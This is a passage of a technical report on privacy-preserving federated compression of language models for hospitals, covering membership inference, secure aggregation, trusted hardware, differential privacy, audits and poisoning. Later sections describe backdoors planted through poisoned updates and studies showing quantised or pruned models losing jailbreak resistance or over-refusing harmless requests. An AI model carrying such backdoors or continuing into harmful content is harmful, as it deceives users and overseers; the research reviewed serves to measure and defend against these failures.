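Everyone who receives the finished model can study it for as long as they like. If the hospitals fine-tuned it, membership inference is the best-documented risk. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA-2 models with LoRA adapters trained cautiously to limit memorisation. The attacker had the fine-tuned model and the public original. If both models predict a text well, it may be easy to predict, but if only the fine-tuned model does, the text was probably in the training data. The attack's AUC was 0.765 on news articles, 0.721 on assistant conversations and 0.775 on medical questions.

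The strongest membership tests usually need many reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. Hospitals shouldn't rely on this compute requirement for protection. If a federation uses an open model, the attacker can use the original as one reference without training it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also shows how to replace reference models by testing the target model on similar examples. On image classifiers, this closed much of the gap with attacks that need more compute.

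Membership tests are much weaker on the data used to pretrain large models. Ran and colleagues report that the tests perform close to guessing when the comparison is fair. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links similar findings to very large training collections and few passes over them. A hospital's fine-tuning set is much smaller, so these findings give its patients little reassurance.

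Compressing the model can reduce the risk of revealing training data, but the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) quantised models after training and measured how many training images an attacker could identify while mistaking only one in a thousand other images for training images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the attacker identified 37.7% of the training images from the full-precision model and about as many from the 4-bit model, the precision hospitals are most likely to use. With one quantisation method, the figure fell to 22.0% at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits, where each weight has only three possible values. Accuracy fell from 70.2% before quantisation to 62.4% at 1.58 bits.

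Pruning can also remove private details, but only if it targets them. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned language models on collections containing personal information, such as court cases and user reviews. They trained a second copy on the same texts with the personal details replaced, then compared the two copies to find neurons that respond to those details. Removing 1.6% of the neurons cut attackers' accuracy at guessing a hidden personal detail by a factor of up to 7.4, and the share of details they could extract by a factor of up to 13.9. For most of the models, perplexity on new text rose by no more than 16%.

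Removing 1.6% of the neurons barely makes a model smaller, and removing neurons at random gave less protection. Ordinary pruning keeps the weights that matter most to the output, whether or not they store private details. The result therefore shows that a separate clean-up step can help, not that pruning half of a model makes it private.

Even if the hospitals compress a model without any training, the result still contains some information about their calibration text. Anyone with the public original can compare the two models and recover the final mask. The inequalities from a Wanda mask then apply to the combined text of all the hospitals, so they reveal less about any one hospital than its own mask would.

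Releasing several versions of a model, such as a pruned one for one hospital's hardware and a 4-bit one for another's, can reveal more about the training data. Huang and colleagues prove that access to another model trained on the same data never weakens the best possible test of whether a record was in that data, because the attacker can always ignore the extra model. In their experiments, the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. But those models did different tasks, and similar models added less.

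Compressed copies of one model are very similar. If a hospital makes them from a public full-size model, using a known method and public text, they reveal nothing new, since an attacker could make the same copies. The order of release matters more. If the hospitals release a 2-bit model partly because it leaks less, they lose that benefit once they share the full-precision version.

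## Adding a privacy guarantee

The hospitals can defend against these attacks by using secure aggregation or trusted hardware to hide their messages from the server. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the results by adding random noise, so that no single record can change them much. If the hospitals worry about both the server and the people who receive the finished model, they need both kinds of defence.

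### How secure aggregation hides a message

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the participants' messages without seeing any individual message. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its message and the other subtracts it, so the number cancels out when the server adds the messages.

Suppose three hospitals hold the values 12, 30 and 7. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 161 becomes 61 and −4 becomes 96.

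| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 12 | 30 | 7 | 49 |
| Number shared by A and B | +58 | −58 | | 0 |
| Number shared by A and C | +91 | | −91 | 0 |
| Number shared by B and C | | +24 | −24 | 0 |
| Message sent | 61 | 96 | 92 | 249, which wraps to 49 |

The server gets the correct total of 49. Each message could be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the hospital's value, so the server learns nothing about that value from the message alone. For real messages with millions of values, each pair of hospitals can generate its random numbers from one short shared key.

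If hospital C's connection fails, its partners' random numbers stay in the total and ruin it. Older protocols repair this with extra rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that secure aggregation has seen limited use because phones must stay online during those rounds. A handful of hospitals can instead start again with new random numbers.

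Homomorphic encryption gives a similar result by letting the server add up encrypted messages. *FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) applies it to LoRA adapters for LLaMA-2 models and presents it as an alternative to adding noise, because it doesn't disturb the updates. But someone eventually has to decrypt the total, and encryption doesn't limit what the decrypted model reveals.

### Fitting secure aggregation to each method

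Secure aggregation works for any message that the server only needs to add up, including pruning votes, column sums, product matrices, logits and model updates. For federated averaging, each hospital multiplies its weights by its number of records and sends that number too, so that the server can divide by the total. FedSpaLLM needs two totals for each weight, the sum of its surviving values and the number of hospitals that kept it. Secure aggregation doesn't suit methods that compare messages, such as grouping similar written answers.

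The values must be whole numbers, and the range must be large enough for the total. A mask normally takes one bit per weight, but with 64 participants a weight can get 0 to 64 votes, which takes 7 bits. Every participant has to send all 7 because its random numbers cover the whole range, so the 0.81 GB mask for LLaMA-7B becomes 5.7 GB. With eight hospitals, it takes 4 bits per weight, or 3.2 GB. Column sums take only about 6 MB, even with 64 bits per value.

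Some design choices cancel the protection:

- **Layer sampling.** If only one participant prunes a layer, the "total" for that layer is its own message. When four hospitals each prune a random half of 32 layers, about eight layers will have only one participant.
- **Rare survivors.** If only one hospital kept a weight in FedSpaLLM, the total is that hospital's adjusted weight.
- **Very small federations.** With two hospitals, the total still gives each one the other's message. In a larger group, a server that colludes with all the participants but one can work out the last one's message.

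Even when none of this happens, the server still learns the sum of the updates. For eight hospitals, that sum is mathematically one update from a larger batch, and gradient inversion can sometimes recover text from large batches. The attacker wouldn't know from the sum which hospital a recovered letter came from, but the letter itself may name the hospital. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) also note in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* that secure aggregation alone does not guarantee the privacy of the output.

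### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read its memory. It also provides attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which a hospital can check before sending anything.

Trusted hardware solves a problem that secure aggregation leaves open. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding differential privacy to a basic federated system means either putting excessive noise on every participant's update or trusting the server to add the noise. Attestation lets participants verify that the server's software adds it. Trusted hardware can also compute minimums and maximums or group written answers. In principle, the hospitals could run the pooled compression on this hardware, if their rules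 let encrypted records leave the building.

Several organisations already use it. Google uses it for its Gboard keyboard, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes, and for the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Gascón and Raykova describe a newer Google system that runs secure aggregation inside the trusted hardware, so that a hardware failure doesn't expose individual messages. Each phone sends one message, and small groups of phones hold pieces of a key that can unlock only the noisy total. Google plans to use this newer system for SafetyCore, an Android safety service.

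The payments network Swift has tested federated fraud detection with banks. According to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025), the models were twice as effective at spotting fraud as models trained on one institution's data, though the test used ten million synthetic transactions. Google Cloud describes a design in which the federated server runs in trusted hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, describes a finance project in which institutions released data only after attestation had verified the machine and its code.

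For hospitals, the nearest product is NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, which puts the aggregation server in a protected virtual machine. It is still a technical preview. NVIDIA lists remaining risks, including tampering with code before the protected machine starts, application bugs, and attackers who infer secrets from timing or power use.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data into the same coded text, and the researchers used this to extract Intel's attestation keys. They could then forge attestations, and they ran graphics-processor workloads with no protection while still passing NVIDIA's check. Intel (2025) says its protection still does not cover physical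 attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position.

The server's location therefore matters. If one hospital runs it in its own building, that hospital's staff can access its memory, so attestation gives the other hospitals much less assurance. A cloud data centre keeps the members away from the machine, but they must then trust the cloud company. Combining trusted hardware with secure aggregation reduces the damage if either fails.

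### What differential privacy limits

Neither defence limits what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

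Epsilon sets the main limit, and smaller values are stricter. Delta allows a small chance that the limit fails, and a federation should set it far below one divided by its number of records. A delta of one in a million is reasonable for tens of thousands of letters.

Epsilon limits what someone can learn from the result about whether a patient's letter is in the data. Leaving delta aside, the result can multiply their odds that it is by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The table shows how certain they could become in the worst case.

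| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | If they started at 50% | If they started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% |

An epsilon of 8 gives only a weak theoretical guarantee, although real attacks are usually less successful than it allows. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes an epsilon of 10 as reasonable and 1 as strong, provided delta is small.

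The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. A patient may have several letters, so hospitals should normally treat all of one patient's text as one record. Participant-level protection, which papers on phones call "user-level", covers everything one participant contributes. For Gboard, that is one person's typing, and Google trained its models with user-level epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69. For a hospital, it would be the whole archive. That would hide facts about the institution, such as how many overdoses it treats, but it would require far more noise.

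### Clipping, noise and budgets

The standard recipe has two steps. Clipping first limits each record's influence. If a record's gradient is longer than a limit *C*, the software scales it down to length *C*. With *C* = 2, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). The software then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random numbers from a bell curve to each entry, with a standard deviation of σ*C*. As Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, write it for a batch of *B* records,

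$$g^{\text{noisy}}=\frac1B\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2)\Big)$$

Each use of the private records uses up more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, as Abourayya and colleagues prove for a version of their answer-sharing method with private local training. Over many noisy steps, this sum overstates the privacy loss. For example, if one exchange has an epsilon of 0.78 at a delta of one in a million, adding the epsilons for a hundred exchanges gives 78, but an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 10.

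Training on a random sample of records in each step lowers epsilon further. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), epsilon grows in proportion to the share of records sampled per step, but only with the square root of the number of steps. A hospital with twice as many records therefore samples half the share at the same batch size, which roughly halves its epsilon.

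The federation also has to decide who adds the noise. If each of eight hospitals adds the full amount to its own message, the total contains 2.8 times as much noise as it needs. If the server adds the noise after summing, the hospitals must trust the server. Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues (2020), in *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid both problems by having each participant add a share of the noise and using secure aggregation to hide everything but the total. Each of the eight hospitals then adds noise with a standard deviation of σ*C*/√8, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of exactly σ*C*.

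A paper's epsilon may not apply to the server. Liu and colleagues prove that their epsilon is √(*N*/*q*) times as large against the server as against outsiders, where *N* is the number of participants and *q* is the share that takes part in each round. In their language experiments, with 20 participants and a fifth of them per round, the factor is 10, so an epsilon of 3 against outsiders would be 30 against the server.

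### Compressing a private model

Further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data. The hospitals can therefore train a model privately and then prune, quantise, factorise or distil it under the same guarantee. They can also release several compressed versions, which without the guarantee could together reveal more than a single version would. Likewise, a hospital that trained its model privately can answer any number of public prompts under the original guarantee.

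The exception is private calibration data. If the hospitals train with an epsilon of 3 and then prune with statistics from the same records at an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon is up to 4. If they compute the statistics without noise, the finished model has no guarantee. Maddock and colleagues face the same problem when adjusting a trained classifier's confidence, which uses private data a second time and therefore requires adding noise again. The simplest solution is to calibrate on public text or on text generated by the privately trained model, which counts as further processing.

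### How much noise column sums need

Wanda's column sums are the smallest of the calibration messages, about 745,000 numbers for LLaMA-7B, so they are the best case for adding noise. Suppose the hospitals want an epsilon of about 1 and a delta of one in a million for each text segment, such as one letter. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A hospital computes all 745,472 sums for one segment and treats them as a single list. If the list's length (the square root of its sum of squares) exceeds *C*, it scales the list down.
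2. Adding or removing a segment now changes the total by at most *C*. The textbook formula for the noise multiplier gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}=\sqrt{2\ln(1{,}250{,}000)}\approx5.30$$

3. Each sum gets noise with a standard deviation of 5.30*C*. The noise on all of them together has a length of about 5.30 × √745,472 × *C* ≈ 5.30 × 863 × *C* ≈ 4,575*C*.
4. The true total is longest if every segment has length *C* and they all point the same way. With 100,000 segments that is 100,000*C*, so the noise is 4,575/100,000, or 4.6% of the largest possible signal.

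The textbook formula is proved only for epsilons below 1, so it needs checking. The exact relationship comes from Gaussian differential privacy, which Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use to measure leakage. It asks how hard it is to tell two bell curves apart when their centres differ by μ standard deviations. Here μ = 1/σ, and

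$$\delta=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With σ = 5.30 and a delta of one in a million, epsilon comes out at 0.78, so the textbook noise is more than enough. An epsilon of exactly 1 needs a multiplier of only 4.22, which cuts the noise by a fifth.

| What the guarantee protects | Noise relative to the largest signal, textbook formula | The same, exact calculation |
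|---|---|---|
| One of 100,000 segments | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| One of 128 segments | 36 times | 28 times |
| One of 8 participants | 570 times | 460 times |

A standard calibration sample of 128 passages is therefore too small to be useful with this guarantee, although it is plenty for ordinary pruning. Eight hospitals are too few for participant-level protection, which would need about 100,000 participants to bring the noise down to 4.6%. Google can offer it for keyboards because they have that many users.

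Adding noise gives hospitals a stronger reason to cooperate. A hospital with a few dozen passages gains almost nothing from other hospitals' text of the same kind if no noise is added. Once it is, eight hospitals with 12,500 letters each can reduce the noise to 4.6% by cooperating, while one of them alone would face 37%. Adding noise also requires the hospitals to run far more text through the model, but only once.

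Noise of 4.6% is tolerable for typical inputs. Wanda uses the square root of each sum, which halves the relative error to about 2.3%. But every sum gets the same amount of noise, so an input with a tenth of the typical sum has an error of 46% before the square root. If a few inputs have huge values, they take up most of the clipping limit and the noise obscures the other sums. Researchers could measure the harm by adding similar noise to sums from public text.

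Sending the sums one layer at a time requires no more noise than sending them together. Splitting the privacy budget over 32 layers multiplies the noise on each layer by √32, but each layer has only a thirty-second of the sums, which reduces the noise by the same factor.

The larger messages need much more noise relative to their signal. Product matrices for LLaMA-7B have 2.74 billion values, so with 100,000 segments the noise would be 2.8 times the largest possible signal. Adding noise directly to masks is impractical, because one participant's mask can contain 3.2 billion ones. Hiding it with the same guarantee would take noise of about 300,000 votes on every weight, in a federation with perhaps 64 voters. A hospital that wants a private mask would do better to add noise to its column sums and compute the mask from those.

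### What private fine-tuning costs in accuracy

The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of values, so sending fewer values helps in training too. Kerkouche and colleagues shrink each update before adding noise. In tests that included records of 1.2 million US hospital patients, their private models used over 60% less bandwidth than private training with full updates, with negligible loss of performance compared with ordinary federated learning. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models trained in one place. An adapter with only about 66,000 numbers gave better perplexity than LoRA at every privacy budget, and full fine-tuning lost much of its usual advantage. Compressing messages works well with adding noise, though it doesn't shrink the model.

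LoRA has a weakness of its own. If training adds noise to both of an adapter's matrices, the change to the model becomes

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A)=BA+BN_A+N_BA+N_BN_A$$

The last term multiplies noise by noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the term. Liu and colleagues avoid this term by updating only one matrix in each training step. Kim and colleagues choose one matrix per layer in each round, based on which update they expect to reduce the error most.

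Both groups fine-tuned small RoBERTa models on public benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on QNLI, in which the model judges whether a passage answers a question. Random guessing would score about 50%. The ± figures show the spread across repeated runs.

| Study and method | Epsilon 3 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, both matrices together | 86.3 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, one matrix per step | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 88.7 ± 0.4 |
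| Kim and colleagues, both matrices together | 72.4 ± 10.6 | 55.7 ± 1.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, one matrix per layer and round | 81.1 ± 1.3 | 71.5 ± 12.5 |

Tightening epsilon from 3 to 1 lowered scores by about one or two points in Liu and colleagues' experiments and by 10 to 17 in Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues used the larger model but did worse. Their set-up differed in many ways, including six participants instead of 20, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference. Hospitals would probably train only once, so the spread between runs matters to them. A method that averages 71.5 can easily produce a model that scores in the fifties.

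These tables compare private methods only with each other, so they show how much performance drops under a stricter privacy budget, but not the full drop from adding noise. Private training may also be harder in practice than on these benchmarks. QNLI has about 105,000 training examples, while hospitals may have only a few thousand labelled notes, and fewer records mean more noise for the same epsilon. Neither study compressed its model or trained one with billions of weights.

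Many medical federations don't use differential privacy by default. In the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres, participants exchange only model weights, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*. Its platform offers differential privacy and encryption for projects that need more protection.

### Checking the guarantee with an audit

A bug in the clipping or the noise can void the guarantee without any visible sign, and *Federated Learning in Practice* lists verifying a server's differential privacy as one of the field's main unsolved problems. An audit attacks the finished model to see whether it leaks more than its epsilon allows. The auditor plants invented records, called canaries, in the training data and keeps similar ones out. A membership test then tries to tell the two groups apart. Differential privacy limits how well any test can do, so the result gives a minimum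 for epsilon:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{share of planted canaries found}-\delta}{\text{share of left-out canaries wrongly flagged}}$$

If a test finds 30% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, epsilon must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A federation that promised an epsilon of 1 would know that its guarantee had failed. Real audits also allow for chance, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, does by putting confidence intervals around the estimate.

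Mitchell and colleagues audited adapters for Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, after fine-tuning on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages. The original model wrote the canaries with its randomness turned up, which made the text unusual but still readable. The audit used 3,000 planted canaries and 3,000 controls. Because the model needed only a description of the format to write them, the canaries revealed nothing private, and the auditors could read them and plant several copies. Hospitals could generate and plant letters about fictional patients in the same way, during the training run that produces the final model.

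They also audited synthetic text by fine-tuning a second model on the first model's output, then testing the second model for the original canaries. This audit picked up leaks that no single generated passage showed, and it could identify planted canaries and reconstruct some of them. A hospital that sends synthetic records should run this audit as well as read the text.

An audit can expose a broken privacy guarantee, but a low result doesn't prove that a model is private, because the attack may be weak. Rita and colleagues audited the same privately trained image classifiers in three ways. The average measured epsilon was 1.29 with a basic single-run audit, 1.78 with their own method, and 2.99 with an attack that trains many extra models. Audits also have less to detect at strict privacy budgets, because the noise hides most of what the model memorised. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy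 Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that its improved canaries helped less consistently at an epsilon of 1.

### Which safeguard works against which observer

The table assumes that the hospitals know one another and can check each other's encryption keys, so a malicious server can't invent participants to isolate one hospital's message.

| Safeguard | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Another participant | Anyone with the finished model |
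|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Sees only totals | Sees only totals, but can still tamper with the model to make them reveal more | Sees any totals the server returns and can subtract its own part | No protection |
| Trusted hardware | Can't read the messages | Can't read them or change the code, unless it has physical access or finds a flaw | Sees the combined result | No protection |
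| Noise added by an ordinary server | No protection | No protection | Epsilon limits what it learns about a record | Epsilon limits what they learn about a record |
| Noise added by the server in trusted hardware | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies while the hardware holds | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies |
| Noise in shares with secure aggregation | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies, even to a tampered model, if the other hospitals add their shares | A slightly larger epsilon applies, because it can subtract its own share | Epsilon applies |
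| Full noise from every participant | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies | Epsilon applies, but the model is less accurate |

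## Running the federation and checking its result

The safeguards that keep records private also make mistakes harder to find. Nobody can test the shared model on all the records, and under secure aggregation the server can't inspect any one hospital's message, so the hospitals have to do most of the checking themselves.

### Testing without pooled data

Before the work starts, each hospital sets some records aside. At the end it uses them to score the original model, the version it compressed alone and the shared version. Combining the hospitals' scores into one average can hide a bad result. Suppose four hospitals get these accuracies:

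| Hospital | Test examples | Compressed alone | Shared model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| B | 600 | 72% | 77% | +5 |
| C | 300 | 68% | 72% | +4 |
| D | 100 | 74% | 62% | −12 |

Across all 2,000 examples, accuracy rises from 70.5% to 75.0%, but hospital D would be better off with its own model. Its result is the least certain because it has so few examples, so the hospital should test on more records before deciding which model to use.

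Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, point out that ten participants can average 90% while one of them gets 30%. They also warn against testing a model only on its participant's own records. If every scan report at a clinic says "no tumour", a model that always gives that answer scores perfectly there. They propose testing every participant's model on a common test set and counting an error whenever the model wrongly gives an answer that appears in that participant's records. Hospitals could do this by adding a public test set to their private ones.

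Results on real medical questions show why each participant should compare the shared model with its own. In *Flow of Knowledge*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for three participants, each with exam questions from a different country. The table compares the adapter each participant trained alone with the federated one on that participant's test questions.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, own adapter | Qwen3-8B, federated | LLaMA-3.1-8B, own adapter | LLaMA-3.1-8B, federated |
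|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese licensing exam | 89.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| US licensing exam | 69.2 | 67.1 | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Indian entrance exams | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.4 | 55.2 |

The participant's own adapter did better in four of the six comparisons. The paper still reports that federation helps the weakest participant, because it compares the federated adapter with the best single adapter used by all three. That comparison suits a group that wants one model for everybody, but a hospital that could keep its own adapter needs the table's comparison with that adapter.

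The hospitals should settle several things before anyone has seen a score:

- **The tests.** They need the same tasks, prompts and scoring rules, and a minimum number of examples. All of one patient's letters should go either into the test set or into the records used for compression. Naseer and colleagues kept sentences from the same research abstract together for this reason.
- **The file.** They should test the exact compressed file they will run.
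- **The limit.** They could agree, for example, that no hospital may lose more than three points against its own model. They also need to decide whether a hospital that loses more keeps its own model or the group tries again.
- **The reporting.** Secure aggregation reveals only sums, so it would hide the lowest score. Each hospital has to report its own score, or at least whether the model passed.

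Adapting the shared model to a hospital with poor results may not be enough. Naseer and colleagues tried Ditto, a method that gives each participant a personal model tied loosely to the shared one. For the worst-off participant, it recovered only 4–12% of the gap between training alone and ordinary federated averaging. The smallest participants had about twenty training examples, so they had little data for adapting the model.

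The choice of starting model helped more. Across nine pairs of models and datasets, the worst-off participant gained more when the starting model had lower perplexity on the task's text (a rank correlation of −0.87). The models were text classifiers with about 100 million weights, so the result may not hold for large models. Hospitals can still measure perplexity on their own notes before any federated training.

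### How one participant can spoil the result

A single extreme value can pull a plain average far from the other values. Suppose five hospitals of equal size train a model, and four return 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 for one weight. If the fifth returns 47.75, the average is 10.

Real attacks are usually less obvious. In data poisoning, a participant puts false or mislabelled records into its training data. In model poisoning, the participant alters the update itself, sometimes by amounts small enough to pass as normal variation. Either can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Jiang and colleagues note that poisoning a language model takes more sophisticated methods, because the model is complex and text consists of separate tokens.

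Pruning votes limit the damage a participant can do, since each can add at most one vote per weight. One vote matters little among 64 participants but can easily be decisive among four. Calibration sums have no such limit. In the earlier four-weight example, the pooled sums led Wanda to remove weights 1 and 4. If the second hospital reported 10,000 instead of 4 for the fourth input, weight 4 would get the highest score, so the server would keep it and remove weight 3 instead.

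Hospitals that know one another are probably more likely to make a mistake than to attack the federation. A hospital might load the wrong version of the model, count some records twice or use the opposite mask convention. A trial run on public text would catch many of these errors. If every hospital runs the same passages through the same model, their masks or sums should match almost exactly, and the hospitals can compare them openly because the text is public.

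### Robust averaging needs to see the messages

Robust averaging reduces the influence of unusual messages. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe three common methods:

- **Trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. In the example, it drops 0.52 and 47.75, and the average of the other three is 0.577.
- **Krum** keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours. With five updates and at most one bad one, it adds up each update's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The value 0.58 has the smallest total, so it becomes the new weight.
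- **FLTrust** needs a server with a small, clean dataset of its own. The server computes a trusted update *u*<sub>0</sub> from this data and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction.

In symbols, FLTrust computes

$$u=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\max\{0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\}$$

The fraction inside the sum rescales every update to the length of the trusted one, so an attacker gains nothing by sending huge numbers. The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An update that points away from the trusted one gets no weight.

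These methods can also shut out an honest hospital, such as a children's hospital, because its patients are different and its updates resemble an attacker's. Krum discards every update except one. Naseer and colleagues found that the smallest participant's update was nearly at right angles to the group's. If the trusted data resembled the majority's, FLTrust would give such a participant almost no weight.

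The three methods also conflict directly with privacy, because each has to compare individual messages, which secure aggregation hides. In another common check, the server tests the shared model with and without one participant's contribution, but the difference between the two versions reveals that participant's message.

Systems such as ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL let the server check that a hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. This check stops the 47.75 in the example but not a harmful update of ordinary size.

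Kasyap and colleagues' own system can run all three robust methods on hidden updates. It uses several servers instead of one:

1. Each participant encrypts its update so that the servers can decrypt only by working together.
2. The participants multiply their encrypted values by a secret random number.
3. The servers calculate on the encrypted values, for example to find the distances that Krum needs.
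4. They jointly decrypt the results, which are still multiplied by the secret number. This hides the true values but preserves their order, so the servers can sort and select without further encryption.

The updates stay private unless all the servers collude, and one honest server is enough to verify that the others followed the rules. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system is up to 100 times as fast as Prio, an earlier system, and up to 10 times as fast as ELSA. Hospitals could each run a server, though every extra server adds work.

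To guard against a dishonest server, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has the server publish zero-knowledge proofs that it excluded outliers and averaged the updates correctly. These proofs show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under several poisoning attacks, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale tested. The server still sees every update in full, so the method protects the hospitals from a server that cheats in these calculations but not from one that tries to learn about their data from the updates.

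Trusted hardware is simpler for a small group because the protected software can compare the messages without showing them to the server's operator. Whichever method they choose, the hospitals should keep the previous version of the model and go back to it if the new one fails their tests.

### Refusals and other safeguards after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid answers that are biased or reveal private information. Compression can change this behaviour even when the model still performs ordinary tasks well. von Rad and colleagues measured safety with a score that combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), refusal to assist misuse and willingness to answer harmless questions. The table shows the percentage of the original score that each compressed model kept.

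| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Distilled students | 84.2 and 86.4 | 71.9 |

Ordinary performance did not predict these losses. After Wanda pruning, LLaMA kept 40% of its reasoning score and all of its safety score, while Qwen kept 79% of its reasoning score but lost almost a quarter of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between performance and safety was −0.04.

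Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The largest falls were in models with about one to three billion weights, but refusals also fell by 12 to 16 points in Mistral-7B. None of the 22 combinations that used llama.cpp formats at 4 bits or more showed this pattern, although Kadadekar rejected one of them on other safety checks.

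Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, its 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kadadekar had found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusals fell by more than 20 points, so whether quantisation increases or reduces refusals can depend on the prompts and the quantisation tool as well as the model.

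Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the models in both directions and averaged close to zero, so the shifts came from the particular errors each tool made. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict the result, and hospitals have to test each compressed file against its original. They should compare overall rates rather than single answers, because even at 8 bits, 3% to 10% of the answers changed category in one test while the overall rate hardly moved.

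Removing whole layers does more harm. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. They also kept at most 7% of their scores on school mathematics and on calling software functions. *PPC-GPT*, described earlier, removes layers in a similar way.

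Retraining a pruned model helps, but which abilities it recovers depends on the training text. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one retraining plan that included no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A federation that retrains a pruned model only on clinical notes could also end up with a model that refuses too few unsafe prompts, so it should include examples of refusals in the training text.

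The amount of pruning matters too. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp change in refusals between 30% and 50% sparsity with Wanda, in models that handle images as well as text.

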